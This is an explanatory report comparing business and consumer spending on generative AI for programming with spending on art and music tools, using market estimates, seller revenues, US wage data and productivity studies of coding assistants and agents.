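# Why generative AI has sold far better in programming than in art and music

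## Two markets for generated work: code, and art and music

Generative AI is software that produces new text, pictures, sound or program code on request. Companies sell it to programmers, illustrators, advertisers, musicians and hobbyists, and programming has brought in far more money than the creative fields. Coding tools accounted for $34.0 billion of business spending on AI applications by September 2026, more than any other category, according to Menlo Ventures' annual market report, *2026* (2026). Menlo Ventures is a venture-capital firm that invests in Anthropic, a leading seller of coding tools.

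Creative tools have many users. More than 100 million people had tried Suno, which turns a written description into a finished song, within two years of its launch, according to *Suno*, a February 2026 news report by Music Business Worldwide. Two million of them were paying for it, or at most about 2% of those who had tried it. Professionals use such tools too. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026), an account of the creative industries, cites a 2025 Adobe survey of 16,000 creators in which 86% used creative generative AI. Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, sells these tools and has an interest in a high number, but even a much lower one would mean heavy use. Commercial uptake, meaning the money people pay for generative tools or for their output, can stay small while the number of users and the volume of songs and pictures grow very large.

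### What the tools do and how companies sell them

Engineers build a generative model by adjusting a program's internal settings over an enormous number of examples until it can produce convincing new ones. A language model continues text by calculating which word fragments are likely to come next, adding one, and repeating. Code is also text, so the same procedure can produce a working function as well as a paragraph of English. Many image generators instead start from random visual noise and remove it in steps, using the user's description to guide each step, until a picture remains.

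A coding agent runs a language model in a loop. It plans a change to a program, writes the code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, sometimes for hours with little supervision. Every pass uses computing power that somebody has to pay for.

Many customers pay through a monthly subscription. Suno has a free tier, a Pro plan at $10 a month and a Premier plan at $30. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft's code-hosting site, also costs individuals $10 a month on its basic paid plan. Subscriptions suit sellers when customers use roughly similar amounts, but agents make usage uneven. Under Copilot's old scheme, GitHub counted requests, so a quick question and a multi-hour agent session could cost the customer the same, and GitHub absorbed much of the extra computing cost.

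On 1 June 2026 GitHub (2026) therefore moved Copilot to usage billing, which charges for the amount of model work done. The measure is the token, the word fragment that a model takes in or puts out. Subscription prices stayed where they were, but each now buys a monthly allowance of credits. A company with 50 programmers on the $19 Business plan pays $950 a month and gets $950 of credits for the whole team to share. Suppose the team's agents could usefully do $4,000 of work in a month. The company can cap its spending at the allowance, or it can pay the other $3,050 at published rates. (GitHub kept simple code completions outside the credit system, so programmers who only want the next line suggested never touch the allowance.)

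Other generators come inside software that people already subscribe to. Adobe has added them throughout its design programs, under the slogan "AI in everything, everywhere, all at once". Some generators cost the user nothing extra. When OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 3 in October 2023, ChatGPT Plus subscribers got it as part of their plan, and anybody could use a free version through Microsoft's Bing, according to Platformer's *How to see the future using DALL-E 3*.

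The way a product is priced limits what a seller can earn from an enthusiastic customer. A songwriter who uses Suno every night pays at most $30 a month at Suno's listed prices, and someone who makes pictures in Bing pays nothing. An engineering department that keeps finding work for its agents has no spending limit unless its managers set one.

### Some economic vocabulary

Economists call a tool a substitute for workers if it lowers demand for them, and a complement if it raises the value of their work. A self-service till is a substitute for supermarket cashiers, because the shop needs fewer of them. A better oven is a complement to a baker, who can make better bread in the same time. Many tools are both, depending on who uses them. An image generator may help an illustrator work faster, but it may also let the illustrator's clients make the images themselves.

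Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would pay for something rather than go without it. A commuter caught in a downpour might pay up to $15 for an umbrella that she would not consider buying on a dry day.

Value capture is the share of a tool's benefit that its seller receives as revenue. If a station kiosk charges a commuter $6 for an umbrella that is worth $15 to her, the kiosk captures 40% of the benefit and she keeps the other $9. The share can be zero, as when a parent who would have paid $5 for a birthday-card picture makes one with a free chatbot. The parent gains $5, and the chatbot's owner earns nothing from the transaction.

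### From pictures to programs, 2022 to 2026

Generated pictures drew wide public attention in 2022. The first DALL-E, which OpenAI introduced in January 2021, could make images of only 256 by 256 pixels. Fortune (2022) described them as cartoonish, often against a plain background. DALL-E 2, announced on 6 April 2022, made photo-quality scenes with shadows and reflections, at four times the width and height. Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution* called it "a radical leap forward" and mentioned Copilot only in passing, as a tool that helps automate coding. By October, Stable Diffusion, a rival image generator, had 10 million users.

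Copilot went on general sale that June for $10 a month. GitHub (2022) presented it as an add-on to a programmer's text editor that suggests the next line of code and sometimes a whole function. More than 1.2 million developers had joined the preview over the previous 12 months. But Copilot assisted people who already wrote programs, and was no use to people who wanted a program but could not write one.

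That limit shaped what people expected. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a short blog post, *DALL•E 2*, on the day the company announced the model. He recalled the conventional wisdom of a decade earlier that AI would affect physical labour first, then cognitive labour, and perhaps someday creative work. "It now looks like it's going to go in the opposite order," he wrote. He said Copilot made coders more productive but was very far from creating a full program, whereas DALL-E 2 could already produce a "complete work".

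Investors drew similar conclusions. In a November 2022 article, the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z 2022) argued that image generation was "a massive departure from code generation" for business because it changed the economics so much more. One of the article's authors had retrained an image model on a few dozen photographs of himself and could then generate a portrait of himself as Captain America by typing a few words. As late as October 2023, a Fortune report on a conference appearance by Altman linked the new threat to white-collar jobs with AI's ability to be creative (Fortune 2023).

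Not everyone ranked pictures ahead of code. Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI*, an investor essay of September 2022, expressed excitement about cinema, games and architecture, and included a timeline of when models for each kind of work might mature. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the timeline showed that Sequoia expected models for code, language and images to largely replace human labour or comprehensively complement it by 2030. Sequoia also compared the generative products of the day to the first iPhone apps, which it called "somewhat gimmicky and thin", and listed copyright, trust and cost among the obstacles to making money from them.

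The later sales figures count against a16z's expectation more clearly than against Altman's. Altman forecast which work machines would take over first, and revenue is a poor measure of that. If a café owner stops hiring an illustrator and makes the menu pictures with a free chatbot, a machine has taken over the work without bringing in any revenue. The comparison between a full program and a "complete work" did not account for how soon coding tools would do more than complete lines, or how much companies would pay once they did.

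In the previous edition of Menlo's market report, *2025*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) date the first breakout of coding tools to mid-2024, when Anthropic released its Claude Sonnet 3.5 model. They estimate that business spending on such tools then rose from $550 million to $4.0 billion in one year. Code completion, an improved version of the 2022 product, still accounted for $2.3 billion of the 2025 total, while agents and tools that build whole applications had grown from almost nothing.

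Agents were the main development after November 2025. Menlo Ventures says the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that month was the point at which a model could carry out long tasks with limited human oversight. It cites data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, where agent traffic tripled in the week after the release and overtook human traffic in early February 2026. Menlo has a stake in Anthropic, so some caution is due about giving one product so much credit, and OpenRouter's customers are developers, who are not typical of the public. GitHub's change of billing is better evidence of the same shift. GitHub said it made the change because agent sessions were becoming the default way to use Copilot and it could no longer sustain the old pricing.

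### Who pays

Three kinds of buyer pay for art and music, and they want different things, so a tool can succeed with one kind and fail with the others.

Listeners pay for streaming subscriptions and collectors pay for pictures. Both are buying finished work, so neither needs a generator. The large sums in music come from listeners. Recorded music earned $31.7 billion in 2025, according to Tianshi, writing for the investor-run site Contrary Research, who adds that most people listen to music and far fewer make it. To earn money from listeners, an AI company has to sell them songs or sell tools to the people whose songs they already pay for.

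Businesses commission creative work to use in something else, such as a picture for an advertising campaign or scenery and voices for a game. In an early example of using AI for this, the director Karen X Cheng made a cover for *Cosmopolitan* with DALL-E 2 in the summer of 2022. In an account published by OpenAI, Cheng compared the tool to a musical instrument that takes practice, and described months of trading tips with other users about camera angles and lighting, so the magazine still relied on a skilled person. In May 2026 Woodbridge and O'Hare wrote that generative tools were in the production pipeline at every studio, label and agency. That is a sweeping claim, and their own book includes a dissenter, Charles Cecil of Revolution Software, the studio behind the *Broken Sword* games, who called AI "an expensive mistake".

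Other users are hobbyists, who make things for pleasure. In *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly*, Suno's chief executive, Shulman (2026), writes that most music on Suno is personal, such as a lullaby for a child or a song for a partner, which its maker may never release. Shulman had good reason to stress private use, having to announce download limits meant to stop people flooding streaming services with generated songs. Still, the description fits Suno's presentation of itself as "creative entertainment". Such a hobbyist weighs spending $10 a month against other ways to spend an evening. The song may matter a great deal to its maker, but it brings in no income to pay for more.

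Some people write code as a hobby too, and many programmers pay for their own tools, but the usual buyer is an employer. GitHub (2022) released a business version of Copilot in December of the product's first year on sale, at $19 per user per month, after hearing that companies wanted an easy way to buy it for their teams. Employees often choose a tool before their company does. Tully and colleagues describe developers who try a tool on their own, find it useful at work and create the demand that leads to a company contract. Cursor, a code editor built around AI, reached $200 million in revenue before it hired any salespeople for large companies.

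Large employers are more likely than others to be expanding their use of coding agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that about two in ten organisations surveyed by McKinsey, the consulting firm, were doing so, and that the share was 31% among those with annual revenue above $1 billion. How much an employer will pay depends on what the software earns or saves for the business, and on what the same work would otherwise have cost in salaries. A game studio that commissions artwork makes the same kind of calculation, but a listener or a hobbyist does not, so comparing code with art partly means comparing company budgets with household ones.

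### Proposed reasons for the gap

Six explanations deserve a test, and more than one of them may be right:

- Working time: the hours that coding tools save may be worth far more in wages than the hours that creative tools save.
- Checking: a programmer can run code against tests, while a picture or a song needs somebody's judgment.
- Demand: cheaper production may lead companies to order much more software, while audiences have limited time for more songs and pictures.
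- Audiences: people may pay less for a song or a picture, or refuse it, when they know a machine made it.
- Who keeps the saving: the person who gains from a creative tool may be someone who pays its seller little or nothing.
- Copyright: lawsuits, licence fees and opposition from artists may raise the cost of creative tools and put buyers off.

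## How much is spent on each, and what the figures leave out

### What businesses spend

Menlo Ventures' estimates divide business spending on AI by type of work. For 2025, Tully and colleagues put spending on coding tools at $4.0 billion and on marketing tools at $660 million. Companies spent about $510 million on design tools, or 7% of the $7.3 billion they spent on AI for particular departments. Menlo treated the creator economy as a separate industry and put spending on tools for it at $360 million.

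By those figures, coding tools earned about 4.6 times as much as design and creator tools combined. Counting all marketing tools as creative lowers the ratio to 2.6, but this overstates creative revenue because some marketing tools only manage campaigns.

The gap was much wider a year later. By September 2026, coding accounted for $34.0 billion, or 44%, of the $77.3 billion that Menlo Ventures estimates businesses spent on AI applications. Marketing had reached only $1.2 billion, according to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026), a summary of Menlo's report for business software sellers.

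| Menlo category | 2025 | September 2026, annualised |
|---|---|---|
| All AI applications | $19 billion | $77.3 billion |
| Coding | $4.0 billion | $34.0 billion |
| Chatbots and general assistants | $8.4 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Marketing | $660 million | $1.2 billion |
| Design | about $510 million | not in SaaStr's breakdown |
| Creator tools | $360 million | not in SaaStr's breakdown |

Coding and chatbots account for $59.0 billion of the 2026 total, and healthcare, marketing and the four other departments with a published figure account for another $11.5 billion. That leaves about $6.8 billion for everything else, including law, finance and government, which is therefore the upper limit for the two missing figures, design and creator tools. Even if all of it had gone to those two, coding would still have received five times as much.

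The true ratio is probably a good deal higher. Marketing spending grew 1.8 times over the year. If spending on design and creator tools grew at the same rate, it reached about $1.6 billion, and spending on coding was more than 20 times as much. If spending on design and creator tools instead roughly tripled, as it did for non-coding applications as a whole, it reached $2.6 billion, and the ratio was 13.

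### How Menlo gets its numbers

Menlo combines a survey of buyers with its own model of what sellers earn. According to a Chinese newspaper report, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), the polling company Morning Consult questioned nearly 400 US decision-makers between 8 and 26 September 2026. The respondents together oversee more than $4 billion of AI spending, but the totals still depend on Menlo's model.

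Menlo's stake in Anthropic is relevant to these figures because Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shares most of the coding market with OpenAI's Codex. Menlo attributes $24 billion of the $34.0 billion in enterprise coding spending to the AI laboratories' coding agents. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) lists Cursor, Cognition, Factory and Lovable among the leading independent sellers that share the rest.

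Menlo also changed its 2025 baseline for all business spending on generative AI, from $37 billion in its first estimate to $33 billion in its 2026 report. The newer figure covers "deployment", meaning the use of AI rather than the building of models. The $4 billion difference matches what Menlo had originally assigned to model training, which probably explains the change. The coding baseline may have changed as well. Menlo says coding spending grew 7.7 times, which implies a 2025 figure of about $4.4 billion rather than the $4.0 billion it published that year.

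A larger problem is that the 2026 figures are run rates. THE Journal's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth, Report Finds* (2026) points out that $176.8 billion is the annual pace that spending on AI deployment had reached by September, and that companies had paid far less than that by then. SaaStr treated it as a total for the year, writing that companies "will spend" that much in 2026.

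The distinction between an annual rate and actual spending matters most where spending is growing fastest. If spending rises by a steady percentage each month, from an annual rate of *a* to an annual rate of *b* over one year, buyers pay (*b* − *a*) ÷ ln(*b*/*a*) during that year, where ln is the natural logarithm. The annual rate for coding rose from $4.4 billion to $34.0 billion, so if growth was steady, companies paid about $14.5 billion over those twelve months, less than half of the headline figure.

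A small number of very heavy spenders also pull the totals up. Average AI spending among Menlo's respondents was 4.7 times the previous year's, but the median was only 2.2 times, according to THE Journal. Spending looks even more lopsided in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), which uses card and invoice records from Ramp, a company that handles business expenses. In October 2026 the top 1% of firms spent a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm spent $16.32.

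At the median rate, a company with 50 employees spends $816 a month on AI of all kinds. It may well spend as much on pictures as on code. The gap between the two in the national totals reflects the minority of firms that run agents all day.

Creative tools come out ahead when sellers are counted instead of dollars. *The AI Application Spending Report*, from a16z, ranks the AI companies that startups pay. Its largest category by number of sellers is creative tools, which includes Freepik, ElevenLabs, Canva and Midjourney. Startups evidently pay for creative tools, but they spread the money over many sellers.

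### What individual users spend

Anthropic gave some figures for spending per user in the prospectus for its share listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with US regulators on 26 October 2026. Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026) and a Chinese article on the filing, 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, both report that business users on the Enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code spent an average of less than $75 a month in the third quarter. The top 5% of Enterprise users with Claude Code spent about 20 times as much, or up to roughly $1,500 a month.

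That comparison sets the heaviest coders against the average of everybody else, so it does not mean that a typical coder spends 20 times as much as a typical office worker. If the other 95% of Claude Code users spend $75 a month each, the average for all its users is about $146, or twice the figure for non-coders. If the other 95% spend $300 each, the average is $360, or nearly five times the figure for non-coders. Either case fits what Anthropic disclosed.

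The users without Claude Code are also a mixed group that includes people in marketing and presumably lawyers and accountants, and Anthropic's accounts do not cover its rivals in art and music. The figures are therefore better evidence of how coding agents earn money than of the gap between code and art. According to 华尔街见闻, Anthropic received $13.1 billion from usage billing in the first half of 2026 and $3.2 billion from subscriptions. Not all of the usage revenue came from coding, since companies also pay by usage to build their own products on Anthropic's models.

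### What the sellers earn

Sellers' revenue can be used to check Menlo's figures, although few sellers publish full accounts. The table gives one revenue figure for each of several well-known companies. The Claude Code figure comes from an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Disney and Universal gave the Midjourney figure in their June 2025 lawsuit against the company. The others come from the companies themselves, or in Kling's case from its owner, the Chinese video company Kuaishou.

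| Seller | Product | Amount | Kind of figure | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Coding agent | over $2.5 billion | Run rate | February 2026 |
| Cursor | Code editor | over $1 billion | Run rate | November 2025 |
| ElevenLabs | Synthetic voices | over $330 million | Run rate | End of 2025 |
| Suno | Songs | $300 million | Run rate | February 2026 |
| Midjourney | Pictures | $300 million | Revenue | Whole of 2024 |
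| Adobe | Firefly and other standalone AI products | over $250 million | Run rate | September 2025 |
| Kling | Video | $240 million | Run rate | December 2025 |
| Runway | Video | $5.3 billion | Valuation | February 2026 |

Runway's figure can't be added to the others because it is a valuation. A valuation is what investors think the whole company is worth, which depends on what they expect it to earn for years to come.

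The other five creative sellers' revenues add up to about $1.4 billion. Claude Code alone was earning at nearly twice that rate a year after Anthropic released its first preview. The sum is rough because the dates differ and some large sellers are missing. It also includes revenue that has little to do with art. Adobe's figure covers an assistant that answers questions about documents, and many of ElevenLabs' customers buy voices for telephone lines.

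Suno's figure of $300 million a year is consistent with its prices. With two million subscribers, it comes to $12.50 per subscriber per month, as expected if most choose the $10 plan and some the $30 one.

Most figures in the table date from the winter of 2025–26, before the steepest growth in coding. Comparing Suno's February figure with Menlo's September estimate for coding agents would be unfair, since Suno may have grown a lot in between. In figures from around the same time, the two coding products earned about 2.5 times as much as the five creative sellers. That multiple is much smaller than the one implied by Menlo's 2026 figures, partly because coding has grown so quickly since then and partly because the creative companies sell to many people whom business surveys don't cover.

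### Consumers, bundles and double counting

Menlo's business reports leave out consumer spending on AI, which the firm covered separately in June 2025. Carolan, Martin and colleagues (2025) estimated it at $12 billion a year, from 1.8 billion users. Much of this goes to general chatbots, but creative tools received 45% of what consumers spent on specialised AI tools, according to National Law Review's *Menlo Ventures’ 2025 Consumer AI Report*.

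How much that adds depends on specialised tools' share of the $12 billion. If it was a fifth, which is only an assumption, consumers were spending about $1.1 billion a year on creative tools in mid-2025. That would be more than businesses spent on design and creator tools combined, and leaving it out would make the creative market look less than half its real size.

Some of this consumer spending is for work. An illustrator may buy a $10 subscription on her own card and use it for a client's book cover. Tully and colleagues estimate that tools employees choose for themselves account for 27% of business spending on AI applications, and might account for close to 40% if personal purchases used at work were included. Programmers also buy tools this way, so counting these purchases would raise the spending figures for programming as well as for art and music.

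AI features bundled into existing software are harder to account for. Menlo's 2025 total excluded them, but professionals make many of their AI images in such software, including Adobe's design programs and Canva, an online design service whose paid plans include image generators.

Adobe's AI revenue depends heavily on what counts as an AI product. In September 2025, the company said that annual recurring revenue had passed $250 million for "AI-first" products, such as the standalone Firefly app, and $5 billion for "AI-influenced" products, about 20 times as much. The larger figure includes subscriptions to established programs that now have AI features, so it includes payments from a photographer who has subscribed to Photoshop since 2015 and never used those features.

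The right figure is the revenue Adobe would lose if it removed its AI features. Some customers would leave for a rival and others would refuse a price rise, but many would keep paying. If a tenth of the $5 billion depended on AI, the right figure would be $500 million, twice the narrow one. Adobe has not published the data needed to determine it.

Double counting, by contrast, inflates the totals for both kinds of tool. Suppose a company pays $100 to a seller of coding software, which pays $60 of it to Anthropic for the use of a model. The two sellers' combined revenue is $160, although the customer spent only $100. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* finds that the revenue rates disclosed by AI sellers in 2025 totaled between $100 billion and $135 billion worldwide, but between $63.2 billion and $72.5 billion without the double counting.

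Picture and video tools have similar chains of payment. The company fal runs more than 600 models for other businesses and for hobbyists, according to *The State of Generative Media 2026* (Li and Moore, 2026). Its business customers use a median of 14 models. A single payment for an advertising video may therefore appear in the revenue of the editing app, fal and the company that made the model.

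### Heavy use and small payments

Adobe said that people had made more than 22 billion images and other items with Firefly by April 2025. The product was then about two years old, so the average was roughly 11 billion a year. That September, Adobe's standalone AI products were bringing in $250 million a year. Even if all of that came from Firefly, it would be little more than two cents an item. Most people who make a picture try several versions and throw nearly all of them away.

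Chatbots have the same imbalance. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 but only 50 million paying consumer subscribers, or 5.6%. He argues that coding agents and similar products gave Anthropic and OpenAI the profitable business that chatbots had not. The usage figures fit his argument. Claude Code has far fewer users than ChatGPT, but Anthropic's own research found that they spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

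Low spending is poor evidence of low value. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI gave Americans a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year by early 2026. Consumer surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it, and it is this large mainly because most of the tools are free or nearly free. The estimate covers all uses of generative AI, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from pictures or songs.

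Official business surveys are little help in comparing the two fields, because they put software companies in the same sector as film studios, record labels and publishers. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found in 2024 that 13.5% of firms with at least ten employees used AI. In information and communication, the sector that includes all these companies, the share was 48.7%, the highest of any sector. The US Census Bureau groups film, music and software publishing together in much the same way.

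Eurostat also leaves out businesses with fewer than ten employees, which excludes most of the people who draw, compose and take photographs for a living, since many of them work alone. The official surveys are good evidence that AI use varies a great deal between industries, but they are almost useless for judging whether a record label uses more AI than a software house.

### Do creative workers use more AI than they admit?

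Some people argue that the creative market only looks small because its workers hide their use of AI. The motive is plausible, since an illustrator who says that AI made half of a book cover risks losing the client and some of her friends, whereas a programmer who says the same about her code will surprise nobody and may please her manager.

Surveys may undercount creative professionals who use AI, because those who worry about their colleagues' opinion probably aren't always candid. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question 125 creative professionals about their work. Of these, 97% said AI saved them time, and 70% mentioned trying to manage the judgment of their peers. They had agreed to talk to an AI on behalf of an AI company, so they were probably keener on AI than most creative professionals.

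People outside the arts also hide their use of AI, however. Microsoft and LinkedIn reported in 2024 that 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. If office workers in general hide their use, surveys understate it in almost every field, and correcting for this would change the comparison between fields too little to support the argument.

A stronger objection is that sellers still record the purchases that artists hide from clients. Midjourney receives the same fee whether or not an illustrator admits to using it. Hidden use can distort surveys of workers, and also the part of Menlo's work that relies on managers, who may not know what their designers use, but it does not reduce the revenue of Suno or Adobe.

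Making up a shortfall of about $29 billion a year would also take some 120 million people secretly paying $20 a month. ChatGPT had 50 million paying consumers in early 2026, across all uses. It seems much more likely that the hidden use is real but cheap, and that a lot of it happens in free chatbots or in software workers already had.

### How large the gap is

Comparing the two totals requires some guesswork about creative spending. If business spending on design and creator tools tripled between 2025 and September 2026, as spending on other non-coding applications did, it reached $2.6 billion. If consumer spending on creative tools doubled, it reached $2.2 billion. That doubling is plausible, since Kling's run rate more than doubled between March and December 2025. The creative total would then be $4.8 billion, and spending on coding would be about seven times as much.

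Spending on AI for programming can reasonably be estimated at about four to 20 times spending on AI for creative work. The low estimate counts the entire $6.8 billion left over in Menlo's 2026 total as spending on design and creator tools, as if companies spent nothing on AI for law or finance, and adds the $2.2 billion spent by consumers. Including Adobe's whole $5 billion as well would lower the ratio to between two and three, but most of that money pays for programs people were buying anyway. The high estimate leaves out consumers and assumes that design tools grew as slowly as marketing tools.

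All these ratios leave out programmers who pay for their own tools, so they somewhat understate spending on coding. They also compare rates of spending in September 2026, when spending on coding tools had just grown very fast. If the ratio is based on money paid over the preceding twelve months, the middle estimate falls from seven to between four and five. By September 2026, buyers were probably spending between four and 20 times as much on generative tools for code as on those for art and music, most likely about seven times.

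## The value of the working time a tool saves

Perhaps the simplest explanation is that a tool is worth the labour it saves, and programmers' labour costs more than artists'. The argument appeals to investors. a16z's *Where Enterprises Are Actually Adopting AI* calls coding an ideal use for AI, partly because engineers have always been difficult and expensive to hire. Government figures on jobs and pay make it possible to check how much of the sales gap this explains.

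### From hours saved to revenue

A seller's revenue from an occupation is the product of five numbers:

revenue = workers × share adopting × hours saved × hourly cost × share captured

"Workers" is the number of people in the occupation, and "share adopting" is the fraction of them who use the tool. "Hours saved" is the working time the tool saves each user, minus the time spent writing instructions and correcting mistakes. "Hourly cost" is what an hour of that person's work costs whoever pays for it, which for an employee includes wages, benefits and payroll taxes. "Share captured" is the seller's value capture.

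Suppose a tool saves each user five hours a week, or about 20 hours a month. At $100 an hour, that time is worth $2,000 a month, and a seller that captures 10% of it earns $200 per user. At $30 an hour, the time is worth $600, and the seller earns $60. The gap widens if the higher-paid occupation is also larger. If half the workers in each occupation adopt the tool, the seller earns $1.2 billion a year from an occupation of one million at the higher rate and $36 million from an occupation of 100,000 at the lower rate.

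Those two hourly rates exaggerate the difference in cost, which is about two to one rather than three to one. In May 2025 US software developers earned an average of $71.20 an hour and graphic designers $33.92, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). If benefits and overheads raise a developer's cost to $100 an hour, the same percentage increase raises a designer's to about $48.

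### Five occupations compared

Multiplying the number of employees by their average pay gives each occupation's wage bill.

| Occupation (US, May 2025) | Employees | Mean hourly pay | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,687,890 | $71.20 | $250.0 billion |
| Graphic designers | 197,830 | $33.92 | $14.0 billion |
| Special effects artists and animators | 19,970 | $54.27 | $2.3 billion |
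| Fine artists, including illustrators | 11,220 | $35.17 | $0.8 billion |
| Musicians and singers | 36,180 | $60.46 | at most $4.6 billion |

Developers' total wages are nearly 15 times the $17.0 billion earned in the three visual occupations combined. The number of developers explains more of this difference than their higher pay does. Developers earn about twice as much as the average worker in the visual occupations, and there are more than seven times as many of them.

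The musicians' figure in the table is an upper limit, calculated as if they all worked 40 hours a week all year. Few do, which is why the government publishes only an hourly rate for them. Including them at that figure lowers the ratio to just under 12.

Wider definitions lower the ratio further, to 6.6. All software and web developers, programmers and testers together earn $301 billion, and all art and design workers earn $45 billion. But the art and design group includes florists and window dressers, who account for about a fifth of its pay.

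The survey behind the table also leaves out the self-employed, who make up a much larger share of workers in art than in programming. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* lists 1,717,800 developer jobs in 2025, including self-employment, which is only 2% more than the number of employees. In the same year, 63% of the 51,900 animators and special effects artists worked for themselves, according to the Bureau's *Special Effects Artists and Animators*. The share was 58% among craft and fine artists, according to the Bureau's *Craft and Fine Artists*, and about 18% among graphic designers, according to *Employment Prospects*, a careers guide from Vault.

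If the self-employed earned as much as employees, the visual occupations' total would rise to about $25 billion, a tenth of the developers' total. Musicians' earnings are harder to include. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Musicians and Singers* lists 169,800 jobs in 2024, 47% of them self-employed. If everyone in those jobs worked half time at the employees' hourly rate, they would earn $10.7 billion, and the developers' total would be seven times that of the visual occupations and musicians combined.

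### How much of the gap this explains

If adoption, hours saved and value capture were the same in every occupation, spending on coding tools should therefore be seven to 15 times spending on creative tools. The estimate from actual spending was four to 20 times, and most likely about seven. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the difference in the value of working time could explain the whole gap.

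The comparison flatters the argument, however, because consumers accounted for almost half of the creative spending in that estimate. Many of them are hobbyists, whose songs and pictures save nobody's wages. Business spending is a fairer test. In September 2026 businesses were spending roughly 13 to 21 times as much on coding tools as on design and creator tools. Set against the ratio of 10 that includes self-employed visual artists, those figures leave a factor of between 1.3 and two unexplained. Set against the ratio of 15 for employees alone, they leave little or nothing. (The wage figures cover only the United States, so all of this assumes that other countries employ programmers and artists in similar proportions.)

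The timing is a bigger problem for the wage-bill explanation. In 2025 businesses spent 4.6 times as much on coding tools as on design and creator tools, a far lower ratio than wage bills would suggest. The ratio then roughly tripled in a year. Wage bills change too slowly to have caused that. The US government expects the number of developers to grow by only 10% over the decade to 2035.

Flat monthly fees may explain why the spending ratio began so low, since they make revenue depend on the number of users and not on what their time is worth. Including the self-employed, there are 5.3 times as many developers as designers, animators and fine artists combined, which is close to the 2025 spending ratio of 4.6. The match may be partly coincidence, but code completion, typically sold for a fixed fee, still made up the larger part of coding revenue that year.

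Spending on AI coding tools grew 7.7 times in a year, according to Menlo's figures. Tully and colleagues report that half of developers were already using these tools daily in 2025, so the share adopting them could at most double. The number of developers and their pay stayed almost constant, so the value of the work saved per user, multiplied by the share of that value that sellers captured, must have risen nearly fourfold.

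### How much time programmers save

In the best-known early trial of Copilot, Peng and colleagues recruited freelance developers through Upwork and had them write the same small web server in JavaScript. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%), according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The job was short and self-contained, so the result is weak evidence of how much time Copilot saves on a large program that a company has been adding to for years.

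Cui and colleagues tested Copilot in three field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 firm. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that the experiments covered 4,867 developers and that those with the tool completed 26% more tasks. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), junior developers made most of the gains, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

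Both results date from the period when the tools mainly suggested the next few lines of code, but even then sellers were capturing little of the benefit. If the additional tasks were as useful as the others, each developer produced extra output worth 26% of a salary, or about $3,200 a month at average US developer pay in 2025. Copilot's business plan cost $19 a month, or 0.6% of that.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, obtained a very different result in 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers still believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%. This is a good reason to distrust surveys in which programmers report large savings.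 The study is weaker evidence about today's tools, because METR collected the data between February and June 2025, before agents were widely used.

METR started a second trial that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers.

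METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most kept dropping out. Some developers refused to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to do them by hand. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

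Later evidence suggests larger savings but is less rigorous. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that the tasks seven of its own technical staff did with Claude Code in January 2026 would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without it. The paper treats this as a soft upper limit on the real benefit, because people give an agent the jobs it is good at and may not have done some of them without it.

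METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about the speed and value of their work with AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to two times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. By these estimates, an employer's gain from such a worker rose from 30% to 100% of the value the worker produced without AI, more than tripling in a year.

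That is close to the fourfold rise that the spending figures require, although the survey probably overstates the level. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. METR's own employees, who knew that beliefs and measurements had differed in the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Investors' claims call for more skepticism. For example, a16z says its portfolio companies report that their best engineers have become 10 to 20 times as productive.

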